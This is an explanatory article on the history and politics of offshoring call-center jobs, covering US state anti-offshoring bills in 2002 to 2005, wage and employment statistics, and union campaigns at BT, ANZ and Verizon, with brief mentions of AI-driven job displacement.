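# Call-Center Offshoring and the Politics of AI Job Displacement

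## How call-center work moved abroad

In a call center, workers usually known as agents answer or make customer calls, whether in one building or from home. They take orders, explain bills, help with technical faults, chase debts and conduct surveys. Since the late 1990s American companies have moved much of this work to lower-wage countries, first mainly India and later mainly the Philippines, and British and Australian companies have made similar moves. From about 2002 the moves became a political fight, and unions, legislators and irritated customers tried disclosure bills, limits on public contracts, strikes and aid for people who had lost their jobs. By December 2026 the same unions and some of the same legislators were applying those measures to artificial intelligence, which can now take the calls itself.

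Public debate often confuses outsourcing, which changes who employs the agents, with offshoring, which changes where they work. Suppose a phone company has a call center in Ohio. If it pays a contractor in Texas to answer its calls, it outsources the work, but every job stays in the United States. If it closes the Ohio center and opens its own in Manila, it offshores the work without outsourcing it. If it hires a Manila firm instead, it does both. If it later brings the calls back to the United States, it reshores them, which the US government's 2026 proposals call onshoring.

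Companies have taken each of these routes. Hewlett-Packard moved 1,200 customer service jobs from Florida to its own center in India in the early 2000s, according to *Kerry Aims to Protect U.S. Jobs* (2003), a fact sheet from the office of Senator John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, in support of his bill. T-Mobile closed seven American call centers in 2012, put 3,300 employees out of work and moved jobs to Honduras and the Philippines, according to *Offshoring Security* (2013), a report by the Communications Workers of America, the union that has campaigned longest on the issue. Evidence of reshoring is thinner. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone and internet companies, wrote in *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026) that some businesses had brought call centers home and re-employed Americans, but it named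 none of them.

### What made the work movable

In *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?*, the Princeton economist Alan Blinder (2009) argued that whether a service job can move abroad depends much less on the skill and schooling it requires than on whether the service can be delivered electronically over a long distance with little or no loss of quality. Data entry easily meets that condition, unlike a taxi ride. Phone work came to meet it around the turn of the century, for several reasons that reinforced one another.

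Cheaper international calls were one reason call-center work moved abroad. Calls had once cost too much per minute for a company to route ordinary billing questions through Bangalore, but new cable capacity cut the price steeply. Indian governments also helped by building technology parks with telecom equipment already installed and by offering tax exemptions, as the Office of Senator Kerry noted.

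Call-routing software also helped move the work abroad. An automatic call distributor holds callers in a queue and passes each one to the next free agent, who can be in Bangalore or Omaha. The customer dials the same American number as before. Foreign centers also often show the client's US number when they call out, according to the FCC, and many serve several American businesses at once.

A script, which is a prepared text or set of branching questions that leads an agent through a call, lets a contractor put someone on the phones who has never used the product or met anyone from the company that sells it. Scripting was common in American call centers too. The official job description for customer service representatives in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2022* includes giving "basic or scripted information" in reply to routine questions. The bureau's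 guide to the occupation, *Customer Service Representatives*, lists a high school diploma and short on-the-job training as the usual requirements. Scripts also account for part of the customer anger that drove the politics of offshoring. One complaint on file at the FCC describes a provider's agents as people in a foreign call center reading from a script and giving "no real help at all."

All of this mattered mainly because wages were much lower abroad. The median American customer service representative earned $12.23 an hour in 2001, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2001 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*. The Office of Senator Kerry put the average wage of Indian college graduates at $2 to $3 an hour. The Communications Workers of America reported that call-center workers in the Philippines earned an average of $4,932 in 2012, compared with $33,110 in the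 United States. That is roughly $2.40 an hour compared with $15.90, based on the 2,080-hour year that American statisticians use.

Advocates sometimes exaggerated the pay gap. Kerry's staff wrote that American agents could earn in the high $30,000s or more while their Indian counterparts might earn $4,000, but the official American mean in 2001 was $27,450. Even at that mean, an American agent cost nearly seven times as much as an Indian one, close to the ratio for the Philippines a decade later.

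Companies kept only part of this difference. Kerry's fact sheet cites an estimate by 24/7, a California contractor with 1,200 workers in two Indian centers, that it saved its clients 25 to 40 percent of their call-center costs. Phone lines, buildings, supervision, the contractor's profit and training presumably took much of the rest. One Bangalore firm, for example, hired dialect coaches and taught its agents the names of baseball teams. The savings were still enough to change the industry. By 2004, according to the market-research firm Forrester, clients were demanding some offshore labor even from contractors based in the United States, and IBM bought the Indian call-center company Daksh in response. Other firms set up their own foreign operations, known in the trade as "captive" centers.

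### How many people do the work

Estimates of the industry's size differ by millions. A fact sheet from the Office of Senator Kerry, using figures from the research firm Datamonitor, listed 2.79 million agent positions at 50,200 American call centers in 2001. The press release at the top of the same document gave a total of six million employees. Ten years later the Communications Workers of America wrote of "as many as four million." These totals may be compatible, since a position is a desk that several shifts can share and a center also employs managers and technicians, but they show how loosely people used numbers in the debate.

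The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that surveys employers, has a steadier measure. It counts customer service representatives as an occupation, wherever they work. The table starts with its 2001 estimate, followed by those in the May 2007, May 2011, May 2020 and May 2022 editions of *Occupational Employment and Wages*.

| Year | Customer service representatives in the US | Median hourly pay |
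|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,875,370 | $12.23 |
| 2007 | 2,193,430 | $13.96 |
| 2011 | 2,212,820 | $14.72 |
| 2020 | 2,833,250 | $17.23 |
| 2022 | 2,879,840 | $18.16 |

Employment in the occupation grew by more than half during the two decades when companies were sending calls abroad. Growth stalled between 2007 and 2011, a period that included a deep recession, and then resumed. Employment fell clearly only after 2022, as generative AI arrived, reaching 2.6 million in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025* (2026). The median wage rose by 48 percent from 2001 to 2022, while consumer prices rose by about 65 percent.

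The series is an imperfect measure of call-center employment because it includes people who work at shop counters and in insurance offices. In 2022 only 291,470 of the 2.88 million worked in business support services, the industry that includes contract call centers. By 2020 the official definition also left out people who mainly do technical support, which was among the first kinds of phone work to go to India. For contract call centers alone, monthly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show 269,600 nonsupervisory workers in October 2026.

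Figures for the receiving countries are rougher still. The FCC wrote in March 2026 that one country had over a million call-center workers, most of them working for American businesses, citing a company blog post about the Philippines. India's call-center workforce is harder to estimate because the Indian trade association NASSCOM counts phone agents together with programmers and back-office staff. It put the combined workforce at about 5.4 million in 2024.

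### The forecasts and their record

The political row started with a forecast Forrester made in late 2002 that 3.3 million American service jobs would move abroad by 2015. Time wrote in 2004 that the figure had become "something of a mantra," and Kerry's staff repeated it along with Forrester's estimate that $136 billion in wages was at stake. The forecast covered far more than call centers, including about 472,000 jobs in computer services.

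In May 2004, Forrester raised its forecast of the number of jobs that would move abroad by the end of 2005 from 588,000 to 830,000. It also raised its 2015 forecast slightly, to 3.4 million. Its analysts had surveyed companies, made four trips to India and taken briefings from contractors. They judged each category of job by the nature of the work, how far it was already automated and whether workers abroad had the skills. Forrester also estimated that 315,000 jobs had already moved by the end of 2003, less than 1 percent of the jobs in the affected categories.

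Spread over the whole period, 3.3 million jobs is about 250,000 a year, in a country where employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Losses on that scale could ruin particular towns without much effect on national employment. While politicians spoke of an exodus, Kerry's own fact sheet also cited a Datamonitor forecast that American call-center jobs would keep growing slowly until 2007, by 0.52 percent, compared with 7.27 percent in Canada. The Canadian totals in the document fit only if these are yearly rates.

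In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, Blinder (2007) used the nature of the work in more than 800 occupations to estimate that 22 to 29 percent of American jobs were potentially offshorable, or would be within a decade or two. He said he was not estimating how many jobs would actually move abroad, but many readers took the figure as a prediction. In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in November 2007, Blinder called offshorability a "slippery" concept, though he expected offshoring to become very large as communications improved and India and China joined the market.

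A decade later, the economist Adam Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's risk scores to census employment data for 414 occupations and found no relationship between an occupation's score and its later job growth. The occupations with the highest scores had instead seen the largest increase in the share of Americans working from home. A New York Times report on the study, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), examined the 26 occupations that Blinder had rated most offshorable. Fifteen had added jobs and eleven had cut them, for a combined loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years.

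Ozimek wrote the study for Upwork, an online marketplace for remote freelancers that had an interest in a favorable account of remote work. The employment figures are public, however, and the official count of customer service representatives rose by 31 percent between 2007 and 2022, which is consistent with his findings. His result shows that the feared collapse of offshorable occupations did not happen. It cannot show how many jobs left, because an occupation can send 100,000 jobs abroad and still grow if employers at home hire 150,000 people. Economists who study offshoring across industries have reached a compatible view. According to IZA World of Labor's *Offshoring and the migration of jobs*, offshoring displaces some workers directly, but lower costs let firms expand and hire others, so the net effect on domestic employment is small. The new jobs tend to involve more complex tasks,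 so they may not suit agents whose centers have closed.

### Why the losses are hard to count

There is no official count of American service jobs that have moved abroad, as the Communications Workers of America acknowledged in 2013 while arguing that the total was in the hundreds of thousands. Companies have little reason to disclose the number. Some require their foreign partners to agree to keep it confidential, the union reported, and contractors may pass the work on to subcontractors in a third country. It often takes an investigation to determine whether a layoff counts as offshoring. When Hewlett-Packard moved 500 jobs out of its center in Conway, Arkansas, in 2013, workers claimed that the jobs had gone overseas, and the Department of Labor had to investigate.

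Occupational statistics alone cannot show which jobs can move abroad or why jobs disappeared. Jobs with the same title differ in how easily they can move, so Blinder and the economist Alan Krueger later surveyed individual workers about their tasks. Data-entry work shrank after 2007, but foreign typists, better software, or both could have caused the decline.

The largest gap in the record may be the domestic jobs that companies never created. A company that keeps its 500 agents in Ohio and hires its next 500 in Manila has laid nobody off. Offshoring can also hurt workers whose jobs stay in the country. In *Characteristics of offshorable jobs*, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, argued that the availability of foreign labor holds wages down even if an employer never uses it. The weak growth of customer service pay since 2001 fits that argument but does not prove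 it, because the mix of jobs in the occupation changed over the same years.

AI displacement is the loss of jobs, or of new hiring, because AI does the work. Reduced hiring matters as much as lost jobs, since a call center can shrink for years simply by not replacing the agents who quit. Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* now forecasts this kind of headcount loss, more than two decades after the firm quantified offshoring.

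## 2002 to 2005: the first anti-offshoring bills

The political fight over offshored calls began with a help line for people on welfare. A 1996 federal law required states to replace paper food stamps with cards that work like debit cards, and most states hired contractors to run the new systems (Zuckerman 2008, *The Offshoring of American Government*). New Jersey's contractor was eFunds, an Arizona company whose agents in Green Bay, Wisconsin, answered questions from about 200,000 recipients. In 2002 eFunds moved this 12-person operation to Mumbai.

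Shirley Turner, a Democratic state senator, learned of the move and introduced a bill that March to reserve state contract work for people living in the United States. In an interview, eWeek's *Outsourcing Debate* (2003), she argued that because New Jersey limited how long people could stay on welfare, it should not send away jobs they could do. She also objected that eFunds had won the contract while paying American wages of $8 to $10 an hour, then moved the work to people earning $1 to $2 without lowering its price. When asked, she agreed that her bill was protectionism.

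The state Senate passed the bill unanimously. The Indian software association NASSCOM and other technology lobbyists wanted an exemption wherever foreign work was cheaper or better, and in March 2003 an Assembly committee chairman postponed the hearing.

New Jersey brought the jobs back anyway by renegotiating its contract that April, when eFunds agreed to move the help line to Camden. According to Lyne (2003), in *Political Storm Pushes Outsourced New Jersey Center Onshore*, this cost $73,800 a month more than Mumbai, and the state paid the difference. That is $885,600 a year, which Pew Charitable Trusts and other news services later reported as "nearly $1 million." The move brought back 12 jobs, so the extra cost was $73,800 per job each year. The Camden agents were to earn $10 to $12 an hour, or roughly $21,000 to $25,000 a year, so the extra cost of each job was about three times the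 worker's pay.

Lyne put the total monthly cost in Camden at $340,000, while the Communications Workers of America (CWA) put it at $410,000. Twelve agents on those wages would together earn about $23,000 a month, so either total must cover far more than the phone line, probably the whole benefit-card contract. The two accounts agree on the extra cost. *Services Offshoring* (Haveman and Shatz 2004), a paper for the Public Policy Institute of California, gives a higher estimate of $1.2 million, or $100,000 a job. All these figures leave out the taxes the new workers paid and any benefits they stopped drawing. The Newark Star-Ledger considered the money well spent because the jobs went to the community that the phone line served.

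### How many states had the same problem

A 2004 study by the research group Good Jobs First, written for a union local that opposed offshoring, found that 42 states had at some point had benefit call centers operating abroad. According to CWA's *Offshore Contractors Target State Government Work*, many states had not known this because they had hired American firms that passed the work on. Schmit (2004) reported in *States try to keep jobs in the USA* that eFunds was handling calls for 19 states from India in March 2004. The company said that machines already handled 90 percent of state calls and that fewer than 10 percent reached an agent overseas.

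The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed state officials in 2005. Its report, *Offshoring in Six Human Services Programs* (2006), found that eight states had moved benefit call centers back to the United States. Officials said they had done so to create local jobs and protect clients' private information, not because foreign agents gave poor service. North Carolina opened a state-run center at an extra cost of $1 million a year, and an Arizona official put his state's extra cost at $1.2 million. Nebraska, Utah and West Virginia considered the cost of moving the work back and left it abroad.

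In 2003 the Indiana agency that helps unemployed people find jobs gave Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, a $15.2 million contract to upgrade the agency's computer systems. According to Zuckerman, Tata had bid about $8 million less than its nearest rival and planned to bring 65 Indian workers to the state on temporary visas to work alongside 18 people from Indiana. After the details became public, Governor Joe Kernan, a Democrat, canceled the contract.

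In CBS News' *Outsourcing Backlash Brewing*, Kernan said the contract had been too large for any single Indiana company. He did not defend the decision as a ban on foreign firms, and the state reopened the contract in a form that let local firms bid with partners. Haveman and Shatz, using an estimate that the decision would create 50 jobs, calculated a cost of almost $170,000 a job. That figure covers the whole contract, whereas New Jersey's cost per job recurred every year. Haveman and Shatz also warned that newspapers tend to pick the most striking cases, so the average cost of such decisions was probably lower.

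### Three kinds of bill

Legislators answered these cases with three main kinds of bill, which they often combined. The simplest kind required disclosure of a call center's location. On November 17, 2003, while running for president, John Kerry introduced the Call Center Consumer's Right to Know Act in the Senate. According to the National Foundation for American Policy, a Virginia think tank that tracked and opposed these bills, it would have required call-center employees who place or answer calls to disclose "the physical location of such employees." Jatras (2004), in *Outsourcing of Services and the Legislative Outlook*, a law firm's briefing for clients, noted that the bill did not define "physical location." That left open whether an agent had to name a city, a country or only a region.

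Kerry's bill would have left companies free to move calls abroad and relied on customers to object once they knew where their calls were going. Consumers who preferred American companies "should have the right to do so," Kerry said in CWA's *Federal Call Center 'Right to Know' Bill Joins State-by-State Efforts*. The union also campaigned for similar state bills. Nobody then had good evidence that callers would act on the information, and researchers tested the idea only much later.

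A second group of bills limited what personal data could go abroad. Washington State's HB 2351, from January 2004, barred an agent in a foreign center from asking for personal information without first telling the caller that they need not give it and obtaining "the affirmative consent of the party to whom the information relates." On the phone, the agent also had to say that the center was in a foreign country and that the caller could ask for a transfer to the United States. The Washington State House of Representatives' analysis, *HB 2351* (2004), explains that personal information included a person's name. An agent would therefore have had to make these disclosures and get consent before asking for the caller's name.

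The same bill required agents to give their employer's name and their own location on request, and required foreign centers to reroute a call to an American one if the customer asked. A company can meet the disclosure requirement by adding a sentence to its script, but to honor transfer requests it must keep enough American agents on duty to take the calls. Other states took a simpler approach to data. Tennessee's proposed Consumer Right to Know Act would have required a customer's "express written permission" before a call center could send financial or identifying details to another country.

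The third kind of bill used the state's own spending. Turner introduced a new version of her bill in January 2004 as S 494. The resulting law requires that every state service contract "shall be performed within the United States." California's AB 1829 would have made bidders certify under penalty of perjury that only workers in the United States would do the job. Milder bills gave domestic bidders a price advantage, such as the 15 percent that Delaware's Senate approved in June 2004. Harsher bills in Colorado and West Virginia would have barred companies that had moved 100 jobs abroad from contracts and subsidies for seven years.

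Congress enacted one limit on offshoring by federal contractors. Republican senators Craig Thomas of Wyoming and George Voinovich of Ohio proposed barring contractors from doing abroad any work they took over from federal employees. The Senate agreed by 95 votes to 1 in October 2003, and the rule became law in January 2004. It covered only the agencies funded in one part of a spending bill and was due to expire with the fiscal year. A few other bills would have required companies to give notice before moving jobs. The best known, from Senate Democratic leader Tom Daschle, would have required three months' notice from any company that laid off 15 or more workers and sent their jobs overseas.

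### Counting the bills

Published counts of the state bills differ widely. Most come from either the National Conference of State Legislatures, which serves lawmakers of both parties, or the National Foundation for American Policy. News reports, including Thibodeau's *Lawmakers eye ways to slow offshore outsourcing* (2003) and SourcingMag (2005), repeated these totals. *Offshore Outsourcing* (2006), a survey by the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels, lists the laws by name.

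| Period covered | Reported by | Introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | CBS News | Bills in 8 states | None |
| Pending in December 2003 | Thibodeau | Bills in 4 states | None |
| 2004, to August | Pew Charitable Trusts | Bills in at least 35 states | 1 |
| 2004, to August | Haveman and Shatz | Contract bills in 32 states, call-center bills in 19, data bills in 11 | 3 |
| All of 2004 | SourcingMag | Bills in 36 states | 2 |
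| All of 2004 | Zuckerman | More than 200 bills in over 40 states | 5 |
| 2004 and 2005 | Faegre Baker Daniels | Over 100 bills a year | 11, in 9 states |
| 2005 and 2006 | Zuckerman | About 190 bills | 10 |

Counts of introduced bills differ partly because they were made at different times, as legislators kept filing bills through the spring of 2004, and partly because of double counting. The foundation's running list includes identical House and Senate versions of the same proposal and enters Ohio's HB 459 twice. Its count of four states for 2003 is too low even by its own later list, which contains bills filed that year in California, Missouri and South Carolina.

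The counts of laws differ because the trackers disagreed about what an anti-offshoring law is. All of them include Tennessee's, which Governor Phil Bredesen signed in May 2004. It let officials favor call-center and data-entry contractors whose workers were American citizens in the United States. Haveman and Shatz added an Alabama resolution and an Indiana law that gave local companies a price advantage of 1 to 5 percent. The law firm's list of 11 includes a Colorado preference for local farm products but omits some measures, such as an Illinois requirement, found by GAO, that contractors disclose where they would do the work. Its terms match those of a 2004 bill whose sponsors included a Republican and Barack Obama, then a Democratic state senator.

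By any of these counts, fewer than one bill in ten became law, and most of the laws were mild. New Jersey's was the only statute on the law firm's list that required all state service work to be done in the United States. None of the 11 regulated how private companies handled their own customers' calls.

### The 2004 campaign

Offshoring became a national election issue on February 9, 2004. Gregory Mankiw, the economist who chaired President George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, told reporters that offshoring was "just a new way of doing international trade" and that the growth in tradable services was "a good thing." He added that trade always causes dislocation and that the government should help workers find new jobs. Most economists would have found the remark ordinary. Democrats attacked it at once, and Representative Marion Berry of Arkansas called for Mankiw's resignation.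 Dennis Hastert, the Republican Speaker of the House, said Mankiw's theory "fails a basic test of real economics."

Kerry was already campaigning on the issue. He promised to end every tax incentive that rewarded a "Benedict Arnold company or CEO" for moving jobs abroad, a reference to the American general who defected to the British in the Revolutionary War. His program was milder than his language. He told reporters that he would not ban outsourcing, and by August, according to Pew Charitable Trusts, he had conceded that offshoring was inevitable. He offered a change in the tax rules, credits for companies that kept factories at home, and the call-center disclosure bill.

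The CNN anchor Lou Dobbs ran regular reports, titled "Exporting America," on companies that sent work abroad, and he published a book of the same name that year. In it he cited Indiana's canceled contract and argued that taxpayers would rather have spent the money on out-of-work residents. The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman defended the contract in *The World Is Flat*, arguing that the savings could have paid for more state workers or new schools. A study that Mankiw later co-wrote found that mentions of outsourcing in four major newspapers more than tripled during the election season.

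In Washington the parties mostly took opposite sides. All 19 cosponsors of Daschle's notice bill were Democrats. When Senator Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, offered an amendment to limit offshore work on government contracts, Orrin Hatch of Utah warned that every country in the world would retaliate, and Democrats quoted Mankiw throughout the day, according to InternetNews' *Anti-Offshoring Fever in Senate*.

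In the state legislatures, Republicans led bills in South Carolina, Ohio, Missouri, Kansas and Indiana, and one cosponsored Washington's HB 2351. South Carolina's bill combined all three approaches. Its chief sponsor was David Wilkins, the Republican Speaker of the state's House, and 12 of its 13 sponsors were Republicans. North Carolina's Senate passed a similar three-part bill by 49 votes to 0, and Tennessee's House approved its preference by 96 to 0.

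Some Democrats opposed the bills. In New Jersey, Assemblyman Upendra Chivukula argued that the state should use the savings from foreign labor to create better-paid jobs at home. The Communications Workers of America and groups of laid-off programmers supported restrictions. Executives from Dell, Intel, IBM and Hewlett-Packard urged the Bush administration not to intervene. The Information Technology Association of America, a trade group, conceded in a report that 104,000 technology jobs had gone abroad in 2003 but forecast that offshoring would create 317,000 American jobs of all kinds by 2008, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Outsourcing Helps States' Economies, Industry Claims*.

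Martin and Trudeau (2005) tried to explain why some states produced more bills than others in *The Political Economy of State-Level Legislative Response to Services Offshoring*. States that export a lot usually tend to favor open markets, but on offshoring, the more export-dependent states had more legislative activity, and the divisions followed social class more closely than industry. That fits the sponsorship lists. Unlike a steel tariff, a bill about call centers had no single threatened industry behind it, and it could appeal to office workers in either party's districts.

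### The case against the bills, and the replies

Opponents argued mainly that the bills would cost too much, and their favorite example was New Jersey. Anderson (2004), who ran the National Foundation for American Policy, wrote in *Ban on outsourcing ignores Constitution* that saving 1,400 jobs at the Camden price would cost the state an extra $100 million a year. Wider evidence supports his claim that bans raise costs, but not the size of his estimate. All 15 state program directors who told GAO they had compared prices found that contracts with some offshore work were 0.3 to 24 percent cheaper than fully American ones. Anderson (2005) reported in *Outsourcing saves money* that in Colorado, Senator Deanna Hanna withdrew a contract ban in 2005 after budget analysts estimated it would cost $28 million to $73 million in the coming year.

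Turner replied that taxpayers had never received the savings, because eFunds moved the work after winning the contract and kept the difference. GAO's figures do not settle that dispute, because they came from contractors' bids and renegotiations, and the contractors treated their pricing methods as trade secrets. A state could learn what it would pay to bring work back without learning how much the contractor had gained by moving it offshore.

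Haveman and Shatz argued that a ban changes the outcome only when the lowest bidder plans to do the work abroad. The state then pays more, but no line in its budget shows the added expense. They thought it would be cheaper to help displaced workers directly, and cited an average of $11,600 per person under the federal program for workers who lose jobs to trade. They admitted that the program excluded most service workers and did little for the people it reached.

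The second objection was the risk of retaliation. India raised the state bills at the World Trade Organization in March 2004, and its ambassador there hinted at "negative consequences" for world trade talks. Canada, which also had many agents taking American calls, protested about New Jersey's bill. Anderson argued that such bills would breach the Government Procurement Agreement, a treaty under which member countries open public contracts to one another's companies. This was only partly right because, as Zuckerman notes, the treaty bound only the US government and the states that had chosen to join, and India was not a member. Zuckerman cites protests and warnings from India and Canada but no actual reprisals. Several governors were by then trying to keep their purchasing rules out of a new trade pact with Central America to avoid facing this objection again.

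The third objection was constitutional, and it affected which bills could survive. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations. Courts have inferred that states may not discriminate against foreign commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. In *Japan Line v. County of Los Angeles* (1979), the Supreme Court added that a state may not prevent the country from "speaking with one voice" in foreign trade. Zuckerman argued in a law review article that contract bans fail on both grounds, because they openly treat foreign work worse than domestic work and undercut a national policy of opening government purchasing to foreign bidders. In 2000, the Supreme Court had struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies for doing business in Myanmar.

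Supporters could reply that a state spending its own money is a customer and may choose its suppliers, an argument lawyers call the market-participant exception. The Supreme Court had accepted it for trade between American states in a 1980 case about South Dakota, which sold cement from a state-owned plant only to its own residents. When Zuckerman wrote, the Court had not decided whether the exception also covered foreign trade, and lower courts disagreed. In *Trojan Technologies v. Pennsylvania* (1990), a federal appeals court upheld a law requiring American steel in public works. In the Myanmar case in 1999, another appeals court doubted that the exception extended to foreign trade. The court that decided *Trojan* also hears appeals from New Jersey, so Turner's law had a stronger legal position there than it would have had in Massachusetts.

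The exception protects only a state's own purchases. A state that dictates how a bank's agents abroad answer the phone is regulating foreign commerce rather than buying a service. A disclosure rule that applied equally to agents in Omaha and Manila might have survived a court challenge, because courts are more lenient toward laws that treat domestic and foreign business alike. The consent and transfer rules in HB 2351 applied only to foreign call centers and would have been much harder to defend.

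### Why most bills died and contract rules survived

Many bills ran out of time. Connecticut's Senate and House each passed restrictions in the spring of 2004, but the legislature adjourned before any of them cleared both chambers. Legislators weakened others. Indiana's Senate voted 39 to 10 for a bill to keep foreign workers off state contracts, but a House committee removed the ban. In New Jersey, an Assembly committee let the bill on private companies' call centers die because members doubted that one state could regulate commerce for the whole country.

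In 2004 three Republican governors, Mitt Romney of Massachusetts, Robert Ehrlich of Maryland and Arnold Schwarzenegger of California, vetoed restrictions that their legislatures had passed. Schwarzenegger vetoed five bills on September 30, including AB 1829 and one requiring foreign call-center agents to state their location at the start of a call. He said there was "a right way and a wrong way to expand economic opportunity" and that the wrong way was to restrict trade, invite retaliation or violate the Constitution. Seven weeks earlier Anderson had written nearly the same sentences about New Jersey in the Star-Ledger. The opponents were few compared with the laid-off workers who wrote to Turner, but they had given governors a legal argument to use.

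Contract rules had several advantages. They had a plausible constitutional defense, they affected few contracts, and a governor could often impose them without a vote. In April 2004, Arizona's chief purchasing official changed a rule to ban offshore work on future state contracts. An audit there had found only two contracts that involved any. Governors in Michigan, Minnesota and Missouri issued orders that year on disclosure or preferences, as did New Jersey's departing governor, Jim McGreevey, whose order was one of the strictest. Most of these rules cost little because they left officials wide discretion. Missouri, for example, still allowed offshore work when it was much cheaper.

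New Jersey enacted Turner's ban in May 2005, when Acting Governor Richard Codey signed S 494. A month later the state awarded its benefit-card contract, including the call center, to Affiliated Computer Services of Dallas for $24 million over five years, according to Nextgov's *New Jersey chooses ACS for electronic benefits deal* (2005). That is $400,000 a month, close to the union's figure for the total after the move to Camden. In March 2006 GAO found that New Jersey and Arizona were still the only states with outright bans. Tennessee's law, the first to reward contractors for staying in the country, had produced no preferences by mid-2007, three years after Bredesen signed it. Kerry's bill never came to a vote, but other members of Congress revived its main idea starting in 2007.

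## 2003 to 2020: union campaigns and company pledges

The American laws from 2004 and 2005 that survived left private companies free to send their own customers' calls abroad. Unions therefore pressed employers directly through protests, strikes and contract talks. During this period, some companies promised to bring calls home, usually because customers had complained.

### BT and the Communication Workers Union

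Britain's Communication Workers Union (CWU), which is separate from the American CWA, represents staff at the phone company BT. In early 2003 BT planned two call centers in India with 2,200 jobs, and the CWU demanded that the work stay in Britain. The Independent reported that the union threatened industrial action and that it forecast about 200,000 British call-center jobs would move to India within five to ten years. On March 20 the union held a "Day of Protest" outside all 34 BT operator centers. Pierre Danon, who ran BT's retail business, complained that the union had walked out of talks and was protesting at centers where nobody's job was at risk, according to The Register's *BT boss slams union over jobs-to-India* (2003).

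Danon's complaint reflected a real weakness in the campaign. BT had told its own employees that the move would cost them no jobs. At Mansfield, where the company planned to close a center and transfer the work to Nottingham, a local CWU officer told the Socialist Party's newspaper that 50 agency workers would lose out because they could not afford to travel there. Permanent staff had the power to strike, but the workers with an immediate reason to do so were agency staff, who had little power.

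The British campaign also had no counterpart to the American state bills. Patricia Hewitt, the trade and industry secretary, ruled out trade barriers, and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions, called its approach "pragmatic and non-protectionist." The CWU wanted tougher measures, and its leader argued with the head of the TUC on the letters page of the Financial Times. According to Eurofound's *'Offshoring' of service sector jobs prompts union concerns* (2004), other unions had already settled for softer terms. In 2003 Connect, which represented BT's managers, won BT's promise to avoid compulsory layoffs and make sure its overseas suppliers treated their workers well. The finance union Unifi made agreements with HSBC and Barclays to limit the harm to British staff.

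BT kept sending work to India. In December 2005 it moved a broadband help desk from the contractor ClientLogic, which had 900 people on the job, to the Indian company HCL. In a letter quoted by The Register (2005), the CWU complained that using Indian sites made it possible to deny the 900 protection under the British rules that normally transfer employees to a new contractor.

The union gained leverage when BT needed its members to work the evenings and weekends that Indian agents covered, because British staff did not want those hours. Personnel Today's *BT plan to bring call-centre jobs back from India runs into trouble* described an earlier attempt to return at least 2,000 jobs to give BT's permanent staff work. Unions objected that people with families would have to work until 11 p.m. on Saturdays and Sundays.

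In December 2015 the two sides made that trade. BT's consumer division got a new shift system for its whole British workforce, and in return agreed to use fewer agency staff and to send calls coming back from India to its own centers, creating at least 700 jobs. Mind's *Great Britain* reported that 64 percent of voters backed the deal on a turnout of 74 percent, so slightly under half of the 3,500 eligible members voted for it. BT had already said publicly that it would bring overseas calls back to Britain, but it could have given the work to a British contractor. The agreement committed it to using its own centers.

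A second agreement followed in August 2018. According to CWU (2018), BT's consumer division promised to bring all its service calls back to Britain and Ireland by 2020. BT would hire 600 new full-time equivalent staff by April 2019 and offer permanent jobs to about 1,000 agency workers. Its own employees would do at least 90 percent of British service work, and the union would receive quarterly staffing figures for home and overseas. The union accepted a separate pay rate of £18,250 a year for new recruits to simpler service jobs.

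### The Finance Sector Union and ANZ

Australia's Finance Sector Union won less. Its main target was ANZ, one of the country's largest banks, which had been expanding a technology and operations center in Bangalore since 2003. The union counted 3,500 jobs that had already moved there, according to Finextra's *Union calls on government to protect jobs as ANZ shifts more work*. When ANZ announced a 300-person processing center in Manila, the union predicted that 100 jobs would be lost in Australia and New Zealand and asked the government to intervene.

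The union's clearest result was a June 2009 agreement on measures to maintain employment and support staff whose work went abroad. In announcing the agreement, ANZ (2009) said it had added more than 3,500 jobs in Australia since 2003, which is compatible with the union's figure.

ANZ's head of human resources, Susie Babani, said that displaced staff had found work easily during the boom but now faced a tougher job market. The recession seems to have given the union its best leverage, because it made offshoring layoffs harder to defend. That leverage won help for the people affected, but the bank said in the same statement that it would "continue to drive change in the business."

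Much of this dispute concerned technology and processing staff rather than phone agents. Australian banks continued offshoring despite it. According to iTnews' *Bendigo Bank rebuffs pressure to reveal staff impact of outsourcing*, all the major banks now have technology operations in Asia, and the union recently disclosed that the Bank of Queensland would send 200 contact-center roles to India after signing a deal for AI agents.

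### The Verizon strike of 2016

The American CWA had its biggest success at Verizon, whose East Coast landline, internet and cable television business employed union members. Their contract expired in August 2015. Verizon wanted to send more call-center work to the Philippines and Mexico, use more nonunion contractors and assign employees to other cities for up to two months at a time. CWA and a second union, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, refused all three.

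On April 13, 2016, nearly 40,000 Verizon technicians and customer service representatives went on strike, though the company put the number at 36,000. Pressman (2016) reports in *Verizon Strike Escalates With Armed Confrontation in the Philippines* that the unions picketed nationwide, called for a boycott of Verizon's wireless service and proposed limits on executive pay at the annual shareholders' meeting. Verizon brought in thousands of temporary workers.

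The two sides reached a deal on May 27, the 45th day of the strike. CWA has since called it a 49-day strike, which matches the time until members returned to work on June 1. Verizon agreed to add 1,300 call-center jobs, 850 in the Mid-Atlantic states and 450 in the Northeast, according to Next TV's *CWA, IBEW Members Ratify Verizon Contract*. It also agreed to keep open call centers it had threatened to close, according to CWA's *Bargaining Update*.

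Fortune's *Here Are the Details of Verizon's New Contract With Striking Union Workers* (2016) listed the contract's other terms. Verizon withdrew its proposed pension cuts, added 100 technicians and gave raises of 10.9 percent over four years, up from the 7.5 percent it had offered during the strike. The unions accepted changes that reduced the company's spending on health care for workers and retirees.

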